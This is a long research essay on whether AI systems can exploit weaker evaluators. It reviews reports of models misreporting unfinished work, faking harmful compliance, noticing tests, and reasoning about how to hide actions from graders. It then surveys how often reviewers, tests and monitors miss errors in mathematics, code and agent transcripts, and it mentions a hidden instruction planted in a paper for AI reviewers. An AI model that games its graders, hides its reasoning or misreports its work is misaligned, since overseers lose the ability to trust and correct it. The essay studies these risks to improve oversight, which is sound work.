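Training a model on approval can increase both approval and misleading language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. RLHF also made models use more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

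But training on preferences doesn't increase every kind of dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is deliberately useless. Across six models, those trained on preferences did this no more often than those trained only to imitate example answers. Six models are too few to rule out a small effect, and this kind of faking may earn little approval in ordinary training.

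### Models that seek the appearance of success

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes similar behaviour in much stronger models. He draws mainly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long tasks whose results were hard to check, the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and played down problems.

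In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could handle several operations at once and be interrupted. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested the unchanged code. In its summary, the model described the old functions as kept for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

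He calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking and suspects that it comes from poor grading during reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks. On those tasks, skipping a difficult part without mentioning it may have earned a better reward than trying and visibly failing. The models tended to skip the parts where they were most likely to fail and completion was least obvious, as we would expect if he is right.

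Greenblatt often had a second copy of an AI model check the first copy's work, so neither was more capable, overall or in any one domain. Reviewers still accepted misleading write-ups, occasionally even when he had told them which kind of cheating to look for. They did better with specific instructions, which suggests that they were often able to find the problem but weren't looking for it. The first copy's advantage was that the reviewer partly relied on its account of what it had done.

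This is one researcher's experience, and he acknowledges that he uses models in unusually long and difficult projects with little human contact. A misleading summary can also be hard to tell from an honest mistake. But the observation that these problems appear near the limit of what a model can do fits the idea that training favours apparent success where real success is hard to find.

Anthropic has since reported, in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (a report on the model's abilities and risks), that the model is much less likely than any of its predecessors to leave flaws in code unmentioned. Greenblatt had given about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but he expected it to persist where even experts disagree about whether work is good. He is sceptical of developers' own measurements because Anthropic had also described Opus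 4.5 and 4.6 as well behaved in their system cards. Training can remove the misleading summaries that a developer detects, but it may also reward the model for writing ones that the developer misses.

### Which kind of exploitation is adversarial?

In the strict sense, adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that acts on the proxy to serve its own goal. This includes deliberate exploitation but not an exploit that training has merely reinforced. The assistant that learned to hide error messages need not have a goal of its own or represent the evaluator, so its behaviour falls under the other variants of Goodhart's law.

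Apparent-success-seeking is a borderline case. If a model has learned a general aim of appearing successful and chooses its actions to serve it, the model is acting adversarially, even though the aim came from training. Greenblatt doubts that current models have such a coherent aim. He thinks habits that worked in training, along with something like motivated reasoning, better explain their behavior. He also hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell clear, obviously intentional lies.

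Where exploits are likely to appear depends on whether the system learns them through training or can plan them. Training can reinforce only exploits that worked on the tasks and evaluators used in training, although the resulting habits may carry over to similar tasks and evaluators. A system that can plan an exploit could use it on its first attempt against a new evaluator, in a domain where it has never practiced misleading anyone.

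### What deliberate exploitation requires

An advantage over its evaluator in one domain gives a system something to exploit, such as an error in protein chemistry that the evaluator wouldn't recognize. To use that advantage on purpose, the system has to do four other things.

**It has to recognize that someone is judging it.** Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and current models often have it. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the alignment chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of behavioural audit transcripts. This figure comes from examining the model's internal activity, so it includes cases where the model wrote nothing about being tested.

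Measurements of evaluation awareness can disagree. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 more often mentioned being tested than Mythos Preview did, while data from Petri, an auditing tool, suggested the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates the problem, partly because reading a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down.

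Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can by itself make a test less informative. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by planting a second "flag", the string that counts as proof of success, in the software around some very difficult hacking problems. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions the result because of evaluation awareness. A model that recognizes the planted flag as a test can pass by leaving it alone, even if it would cheat elsewhere.

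**The system has to model what the evaluator can see.** For example, a false statement about a file will go unnoticed only if the evaluator doesn't open the file. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. The summary of the Mythos Preview card reports occasional cases where the model reasoned internally about its grader, including about how to obscure what it was doing, none of which appeared in its written reasoning. So current models can at least consider a grader's view, but this evidence doesn't establish how accurately they predict it, especially when the grader is a person with unusual knowledge.

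**The system has to tell which errors the evaluator would notice.** This is harder than knowing what the evaluator sees, because two evaluators with the same document may notice different things. The system has to know both that its work is wrong and that this evaluator will think it is right. Researchers comparing GPT-5-mini with crowd raters had great difficulty predicting which would be right on a given item, and a system trying to exploit those raters would have faced a similar problem. The evidence that models can do this on purpose is weak. Opus 4.5 did skip the parts of a task where failure would be least visible, but training could have produced that habit without the model predicting what a particular person would notice.

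A system that deceives its evaluator has to keep its false claims consistent with the logs, the test results and whatever it says later. If each check has a 95% chance of missing the problem and the checks are independent, the deception will go undetected through ten checks about 60% of the time and through fifty checks about 8% of the time. An exploit found by training may only need to get past the single judgement that determines the reward.

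The models that Greenblatt describes seem poor at this, or don't attempt it, since they usually admit to unfinished work as soon as someone asks. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* says that good oversight should also expose systems that deceive only to earn reward in the current episode of training, by putting them in new situations where they would behave differently. A system that recognizes those situations as tests would be harder to expose, so consistency depends partly on evaluation awareness.

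### A narrow skill or a result of general ability?

These abilities might be another narrow skill that a system could acquire while still less capable than its evaluator overall. Or they might appear only in systems with great general ability. In that case, being more capable overall could matter, because systems would begin to exploit evaluators deliberately at about the point where they overtook the evaluators overall.

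*Truth and Advantage* argues that a system comes to deceive through general ability. It compares the fact that deception is sometimes useful to the fact that the Earth is round. A developer could train a system to avoid thinking about the Earth being round, but a system with more abstract ways of reasoning would keep arriving at that fact by routes the training hadn't covered. A system with sufficiently general tools for finding and using advantages would likewise rediscover that deception is sometimes useful, even if its developers had trained it to be honest in every case they thought of.

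Some evidence fits this argument. Faking appeared to increase with size among the four reasoning models in *Strategic Dishonesty*, but all four came from one family, Qwen3, and a trend across four models could easily be chance. Models with and without written reasoning also faked at similar rates, which is surprising if faking depends on careful planning.

In Backdoor Code, however, the game in which models planted flaws in programs, greater general ability did not visibly improve concealment. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a lie detector to send suspicious answers to more reliable reviewers. Across models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest to 14% in the largest.

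These studies measure different things, and how often a model tries to deceive may not match how well it can. *Truth and Advantage* concerns whether a system will discover that deception benefits it, while Backdoor Code comes closer to measuring how well a model deceives when told to. The fall in undetected deception could mean that larger models deceive less or that the oversight works better on them. None of these studies compares models of equal general ability that differ in how well they can predict an evaluator, which would be the most direct test.

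The four abilities probably depend on general ability to different degrees. A model could learn to recognise tests from superficial cues, such as an unrealistic company name, without improving at anything else. Predicting whether a chemist will notice an error takes knowledge of chemistry and of chemists, so a specialised system with many examples of chemists' judgements might do it well. Keeping up a false account through months of varied work is the hardest to imagine in a narrow system, because the evaluator may ask about anything.

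Even if deliberate exploitation requires considerable general ability, the system may not need more of it than its evaluator has. Those who expect such exploitation to emerge as general ability increases have given reasons to think that a system needs a minimum level of ability to plan and maintain a deception. A system above that minimum could deceive its evaluator despite being less capable on average, provided that it was more capable in one domain and the evaluator approved work in that domain without an independent check.

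## How weak are evaluators in specialist science and mathematics?

A lead in one domain helps a system exploit its evaluator only if the evaluator misses errors there. Science and mathematics are good subjects for measuring this because most questions have a right answer that specialists can usually establish. But evaluators often have to judge work outside their own field, and even specialists make mistakes within theirs.

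### How much people lose outside their own field

The best-known measurement comes from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and colleagues created it in 2023 to study oversight (*GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark*). They wanted questions that specialists could answer but clever outsiders could not, so that researchers could give outsiders help, such as a debate between two AI models, and check whether it led them to the right answers.

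People who had a doctorate or were studying for one wrote questions in their own fields. A second specialist answered each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and another specialist answered the new version. Three people with similar training in a different field then tried to answer it. These outsiders could use the web but not AI assistants, and they spent over half an hour per question on average. Writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists got right and outsiders got wrong.

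| Field | Questions | Specialists | Outsiders | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 105 | 66.7% | 43.2% | 23.5 |
| Physics | 227 | 57.3% | 32.5% | 24.8 |
| Chemistry | 214 | 72.0% | 31.4% | 40.6 |

Overall, specialists got 65% right and outsiders 34%. Guessing would give 25%, so if people either know an answer or guess at random, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. The specialists' score rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised after seeing the official answer.

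The outsiders did only slightly better than chance, despite having plenty of time, a search engine and years of scientific training. Generalists apparently can't make up for missing knowledge by looking up the relevant facts if they can't tell which of them apply.

The better-known figures of 81% and 22% are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. They exaggerate the gap, since Rein and colleagues chose those questions partly because most outsiders had got them wrong, and partly based on specialists' answers. On the full set, the odds of a right answer are 3.6 times lower outside one's field, a drop of about 220 Elo points, compared with fifteen times and 470 points on Diamond. The smaller drop is still enough to cancel a considerable general lead.

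AI models now score higher than both groups. The strongest model that Rein and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-4, scored 39%. The best model in the four-axis index scored 95% on Diamond, 14 points above specialists. A person judging a leading model's answers to such questions is therefore probably weaker than the model even in their own speciality, though they may still notice a faulty step in a result they could never have derived.

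### Errors in questions that specialists wrote

Oversight experiments usually treat the specialist's answer as the truth. Audits of benchmarks show how risky that can be.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical one takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. A human review followed, and Epoch AI published the results on 12 June. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 42% of the original 350 problems had errors. Epoch AI corrected 135 of them and removed 12. Errors affected 38% of the problems in the hardest tier and 43% in the others, so the problems that presumably got the most expert attention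 were hardly more reliable.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 questions written by specialists around the world in dozens of subjects. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used one of its agents together with independent experts. Published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The benchmark's developers then checked questions in biology, chemistry and health themselves. They reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

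These rates don't mean that specialists are wrong a third of the time in their ordinary work. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The benchmark also accepted only questions that leading models failed, and this filter raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong official answer, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly is marked wrong. The error rate therefore rises from 5% to about 21%.

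Specialists do much better with more time and more at stake, but they still make mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from one of the most selective journals in mathematics. Its authors translated a theorem from each paper into a formal language by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then found errors in 11 of them. In 7 other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

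AI models helped find the errors in all three audits. This is useful to evaluators who have access to such models, but it is also evidence that models can already notice things that specialists have overlooked. Benchmark errors are still a poor guide to exploitation, because a wrong answer key mostly causes an evaluator to reject correct work, while exploitation requires the evaluator to accept wrong work.

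### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians now face more AI-written work than they can check. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged some use of AI, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Then, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium product.

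A computer has checked fewer than half of the main results in OpenAI's release. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% have a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports Lean proofs for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%, on the day of the release. The percentages may differ because OpenAI has added proofs since, or because the first is a share of results and the second a share of problems.

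OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data, not polished papers, and acknowledges that results without a Lean proof may contain errors. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the manuscripts without full verification. OpenAI has promised to withdraw any manuscript it can't repair.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. As Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains, one had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on its construction. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

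Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, takes the small number of known errors as a sign that the model checks its own work well, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake. He also points out that the published summaries of its reasoning show it spending much of its effort on verification. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how many of the proofs anyone has read closely, and there are signs that few have been.

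Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, and specialists have struggled with the writing. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it out as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told *Scientific American* that some of the texts were AI slop, though another mathematician found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the families.

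Even the machine-checked proofs contain a lot that a reader doesn't need. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) analysed 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that 40% of the proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in the main library that human mathematicians maintain. A computer can check such a proof as easily as any other, but a person has to read more to find its central idea.

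*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a checking system called OSVerify, in which one AI agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. It found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and OpenAI's own model had missed all of these mistakes. This evidence is limited, because Liu presents OSVerify as his own group's system and 11 papers are a small sample. Still, if those papers are typical, the manuscripts contain far more errors than the corrections suggest. It is unclear how many of the errors matter. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told *Scientific American* that he expected most results to turn out correct or fixable, but that some proofs would have errors, possibly serious ones.

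By the end of November, specialists had settled few of the most important results that lack a Lean proof. One that nobody had verified is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone yet understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* article. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which searched 38 of the families for new mathematical methods, lists this proof among several that it did not independently check, along with results on Hilbert's tenth problem and the Kakeya problem. It also found manuscripts that depend on other unverified manuscripts, and one sign error invalidated three papers as a result.

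Very few mathematicians would be clearly better placed to check these proofs than the ones who have already tried. Unlike the outsiders in GPQA, who needed a specialist, these checkers are specialists, but they lack time and readable explanations. They may also lack the skill to check some of the results, though it is hard to tell whether the difficulty comes from that or from bad writing. They can at least withhold approval. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed its findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI has held back a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, because a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced of it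 before release.

Specialists had an easier task in First Proof, a February 2026 test in which eleven mathematicians released ten problems from their own current research that they had already solved. Even so, Scientific American reported that experts soon doubted some AI solutions that had looked credible at first. Liu puts the eventual results at about five correct solutions for an internal OpenAI model and six for Google DeepMind's Aletheia, the latter by majority vote of the assessors. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The readers of the 722 manuscripts have far more to check and no proofs of their own to compare with.

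### What peer reviewers miss

Journals and conferences rely on a few specialists to read each paper, and experiments with planted errors show that these readers overlook a lot. In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent papers, each with nine major errors inserted, to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*). Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper, and training barely improved their detection.

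At that rate, each reviewer has about a 29% chance of noticing a given error. Two reviewers working independently would both miss it about half the time, and three would all miss it 36% of the time. Reviewers probably miss the same error more often than this, because an error that is hard for one specialist to see tends to be hard for others. The papers were short reports of medical trials, so they are only weak direct evidence about a hundred-page proof, but errors are unlikely to be easier to find in a longer, less readable text.

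Evidence on AI-written papers is thinner. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), by Yutaro Yamada and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes the best-documented trial. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three papers written entirely by an AI system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-written but not which. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The other two scored too low for acceptance.

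Three papers are too few to establish an acceptance rate, and this workshop, like most, was much less selective than the main conference. Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. It also isn't clear that the reviewers made a mistake, because the workshop had asked for reports of ideas that hadn't worked, and the accepted paper was one. To measure false approvals, researchers would have to give reviewers AI-written papers with known errors alongside comparable human-written ones. Schroter and colleagues ran a test like this with only human-written papers.

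### Honest errors and exploitation

Steve Hsu's paper on quantum theory passed peer review with what appears to be a basic error, and OpenAI published three manuscripts that it had to withdraw over a sign error. There is no evidence in either case that the model was targeting a gap in its readers' knowledge. By contrast, a paper in a biomechanics journal contained a hidden instruction telling any AI reviewer to give it a good review, written in tiny type the same colour as the graph around it. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reports that the publisher retracted the paper. Whoever hid the instruction had thought about what a human reader would overlook and what an AI reviewer would obey, but this was presumably cheating by a person rather than by a model.

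A system that chooses where to make its errors can get more wrong proofs approved without making more errors. Suppose a system makes an error in 10 of every 100 proofs, and reviewers miss 30% of errors. If the errors are honest, and so occur regardless of what reviewers check, reviewers approve 3 wrong proofs. If the system can place its errors where these reviewers never look, they approve all 10. The audits and experiments with planted errors measure something like the 30%, but they don't show whether any system is exploiting what reviewers miss.

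In principle, one could look for exploitation by checking whether a system's errors cluster where its reviewers are known to miss them, but even that would not prove intent. When a model checks its own proof before submitting it, it removes the mistakes it can see, and those that remain are likely to be harder than average for other readers to find. If training also rewarded proofs that satisfied an automated grader, it would have favoured errors that the grader missed. The 722 manuscripts could therefore contain errors that are unusually hard to find, even if neither the model nor anyone else tried to hide them.

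## How weak are evaluators on unfamiliar code and long transcripts?

An evaluator can check code by running it, which is rarely possible with a scientific argument. Automated tests catch many mistakes before anyone reads the code. But reviewers and tests both let faulty code through fairly often. When an AI agent works on a task for hours, the transcript of its reasoning, actions and results may also be too long for an evaluator to read.

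### What human reviewers miss

In many software teams, a second developer reads each code change before the team accepts it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested how well this catches security flaws. They asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations. The researchers wrote the code for the study, so no participant already knew it.

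Each person reviewed one of two versions of a program. Both used outside input without checking it. One allowed SQL injection, a textbook attack in which the input changes a database command. The other accepted numbers it should have refused, a flaw with no textbook pattern. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let those who had missed it look again.

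| Flaw | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of the remaining 28 (46%) | 15 of 80 (19%) |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 of the remaining 52 (13%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |

The odds of finding the flaw in the first review were seven times higher when the flaw had a familiar pattern. That equals a gap of about 335 Elo points, even though the two groups were similar and did nearly the same task. One missing piece of knowledge can therefore matter as much as a large gap in general ability.

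The warning gave reviewers a reason to pay attention but no new knowledge. Nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection then found it, so they could recognise it but had been looking for other things. Few of those who had missed the unchecked number found it after the warning, which suggests they didn't know what to look for. Their own explanations only partly support this, since ten blamed a lack of attention and six a lack of knowledge or experience. Another eight had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had planted that bug in both versions.

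Reviewers do much worse if nobody has told them to think about security. In *Less is More* (2022), a similar experiment with two planted flaws, 33 people reviewed code without that instruction. One found the first flaw and seven (21%) found the second. Reviewers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a flaw. That figure presumably refers to odds, since eight times 21% is more than 100%.

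Experience seems to help less than one might expect. In Braz and colleagues' analysis, neither years of Java experience nor years as a professional developer significantly predicted who found the flaw at first. People did better if they reviewed code often or usually thought about vulnerabilities while programming. With 146 people and about two dozen variables, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience. It also can't show how much knowing the code base helps, because none of the participants knew it.

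These experiments used human-written code, and reviewers may be less careful with code from an AI model. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which developers trusted AI-generated code too much, skipped critical review, and rated it as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary.

### Automated tests as evaluators

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It has no general ability, so it can't be compared with an AI system on overall capability.

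Developers have long measured coding models with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is right. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024, and Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty.

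For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required one particular implementation, in 18.8% they checked for something the description hadn't mentioned, and 5.1% had other faults. One test suite required a function name that the description never mentioned. The 82 faulty problems mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty.

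Nearly all of these faults cause an evaluator to reject correct work, as do the wrong answer keys in science benchmarks. But the audit was poorly suited to finding false approvals, because it covered only problems that a model often failed. When a problem's tests accept wrong solutions, the model appears to have solved it.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and then audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. A researcher using AI agents to investigate the flagged tasks judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate team of engineers, with five people on each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

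This time the audit also found tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the review with AI agents found it in only 4.1%. The two reviews differed most on this fault, which matters most for exploitation. The true share could be higher than either figure, because the filter may have missed faulty tasks that models appeared to solve.

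According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version history. These models passed the tests without solving the problems because they had access to the solutions, and copying them required little programming ability.

The best evidence on how often unacceptable work passes tests comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In its study *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, without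 being told which patches were human-written. They approved only 68% of the human-written ones. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

A rejected patch isn't necessarily wrong, since maintainers also rejected patches for poor style. But The Decoder points out that many of the rejected patches didn't fix the underlying problem, so the tests had wrongly approved them. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so current models might do better. The 68% is also evidence of how inconsistent expert judgement can be, even among people who know the code base well.

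Tests that check too little also let through the incorrect programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment and the planted flaws in the Backdoor Code game. Having AI write the tests may not solve this. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, finds that AI-written tests often look adequate but catch fewer faults than human-written ones.

### AI reviewers of code

An AI reviewer might supply knowledge that a human reviewer lacks. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to criticize code. It caught more planted bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Models are much better now, but false reports are still a problem. *Vibe Coding* concludes that AI is better at finding bugs than at fixing them, and worst at telling which of the bugs it reports are real.

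In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who judged AI reviews of published papers also had trouble checking claims about code. Several were impressed that the AI had read the code behind a paper's analysis. One wrote that a human reviewer would never have opened the raw code to find a particular fault. If the AI was right, that fault made the paper's core data wrong. Another scientist agreed with an AI's criticism that a check was missing, but hadn't read all of the code and couldn't rule out that the check was somewhere else. Others used a second AI tool to confirm what the first had found. The experts therefore had to trust an AI about some of the code.

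Like people, AI reviewers can miss flaws that take specialist knowledge to spot. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in short functions. Some were textbook programming mistakes, and others were wrong only under an industry's conventions, such as how insurers count the days in a year. In a test of four models from three families, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how much outside knowledge the bug required. Each experiment used only five functions, so the individual rates are unreliable, but the pattern resembles the one among the Java reviewers.

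A warning from an AI reviewer can be much more informative than the absence of one. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten coding agents that checked their own work. The agents almost always ran a check, and when it reported an error it was right about 93% of the time, but the checks missed many errors. The 93% may seem to conflict with the conclusion of *Vibe Coding*, possibly because an agent can run its own small program and see it fail, while a suspected bug in a large program may be hard to trigger.

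### Why length is a weakness of its own

An evaluator can understand every step of a transcript and still miss the one that contains the error. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trip-planning agent that recorded the price of one night's lodging as the price of a two-night stay. Later checks corrected a different arithmetic mistake in the budget but not the lodging total. Seeing the error takes no expertise, but a reader has to connect a price in one place with a pricing rule in another.

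Long transcripts also contain many errors that don't matter. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark every error in 50 transcripts of failed tasks. The annotators found 381 errors, nearly eight per transcript, but only one in each transcript was the critical error that led to the failure. The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331. A reader who finds an error has therefore usually found a harmless one, but has to trace its effects through the rest of the transcript to know that.

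Transcripts often contain the evidence needed to catch an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs. Some of these runs included an agent whose job was to verify the work.

People struggle with long transcripts too. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long lists of an agent's actions. Summaries shortened the lists but could hide the errors.

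A better display can help people understand what a coding agent did. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about what coding agents had done. They got 76% right with ordinary logs and 95% with a visual display, although their skill and knowledge were the same in both cases. The researchers were testing their own display on excerpts from coding sessions, so the benefit may be smaller for complete transcripts.

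### Finding the faulty step

Researchers measure this weakness by giving a person or a model the transcript of a failed task and asking for the earliest step that caused the failure. The evaluator already knows that something went wrong, which makes this easier than ordinary evaluation. But it is also harder, because the evaluator must find exactly where the error began, which isn't necessary for rejecting bad work.

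*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, which has 184 transcripts. The best method in the paper found the exact step 14.2% of the time. Newer models do much better on short transcripts but still struggle with long ones. The table shows how often three models from early 2026 found the exact step in tests by Qi and colleagues.

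| Transcripts | Average steps | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, shorter set | 9 | 46.8% | 46.8% | 28.6% |
| Customer service | 29 | 45.3% | 52.5% | 41.5% |
| Who&When, longer set | 52 | 27.6% | 20.7% | 13.8% |
| Programming (SWE-bench Pro) | 120 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 10.5% |

These sets differ in type of task as well as length. The type of task clearly matters, because GPT-5.4 did better on the customer service transcripts than on much shorter ones. The researchers also truncated long transcripts before giving them to the models, so a model may sometimes have failed because the faulty step had been removed. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small model, found no clear relation between length and accuracy among short transcripts, but found that the exact faulty step was particularly hard to locate in very long ones.

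The transcripts in *LongRCA Bench* are longer still, averaging 156 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent OpenAI model, found the exact step in 17% of a sample of 200 when reading the whole transcript at once. It reached 30% with a structured method that first collects suspicious steps and then checks whether each error came from an earlier instruction. The same method improved Kimi K3, from another developer, from 11% to 31.5%, so how a model reads a transcript can matter more than which model it is. Accuracy was highest on the shortest transcripts but didn't keep falling as length increased.

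Zhang, Feng and colleagues also had 22 computer science graduate students annotate the transcripts with the help of AI-written summaries. Two students annotating the same transcript chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of cases. If each student is right with probability p, independently of the other, both are right with probability p². They can also agree on a wrong step, so p² is at most 0.403, which limits each student's accuracy to about 63%.

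People are therefore probably still better than models at this task, although the comparison is rough. The annotators and the models worked on different selections of transcripts, and the correct answers were based on the annotators' own work, which favours them. People also agree with each other more on easier material. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, Qi and colleagues' annotators scored 0.91 on customer service transcripts and 0.67 on programming ones. The programming transcripts were four times as long and more technical, so length alone may not explain the difference.

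### How much of an agent's day can one person read?

In the work on Who&When, careful transcript review took about 74 seconds of expert time per step, including a check by a second expert and discussion of difficult cases. Three experts spent a total of 84.3 hours on 184 transcripts, which averaged about 22 steps each.

Suppose an agent takes one step per minute around the clock, or 1,440 steps a day, and a reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day. The table shows how much of the agent's work the reviewer can cover. The second row assumes that review takes half as long without a second expert. The third assumes a faster agent.

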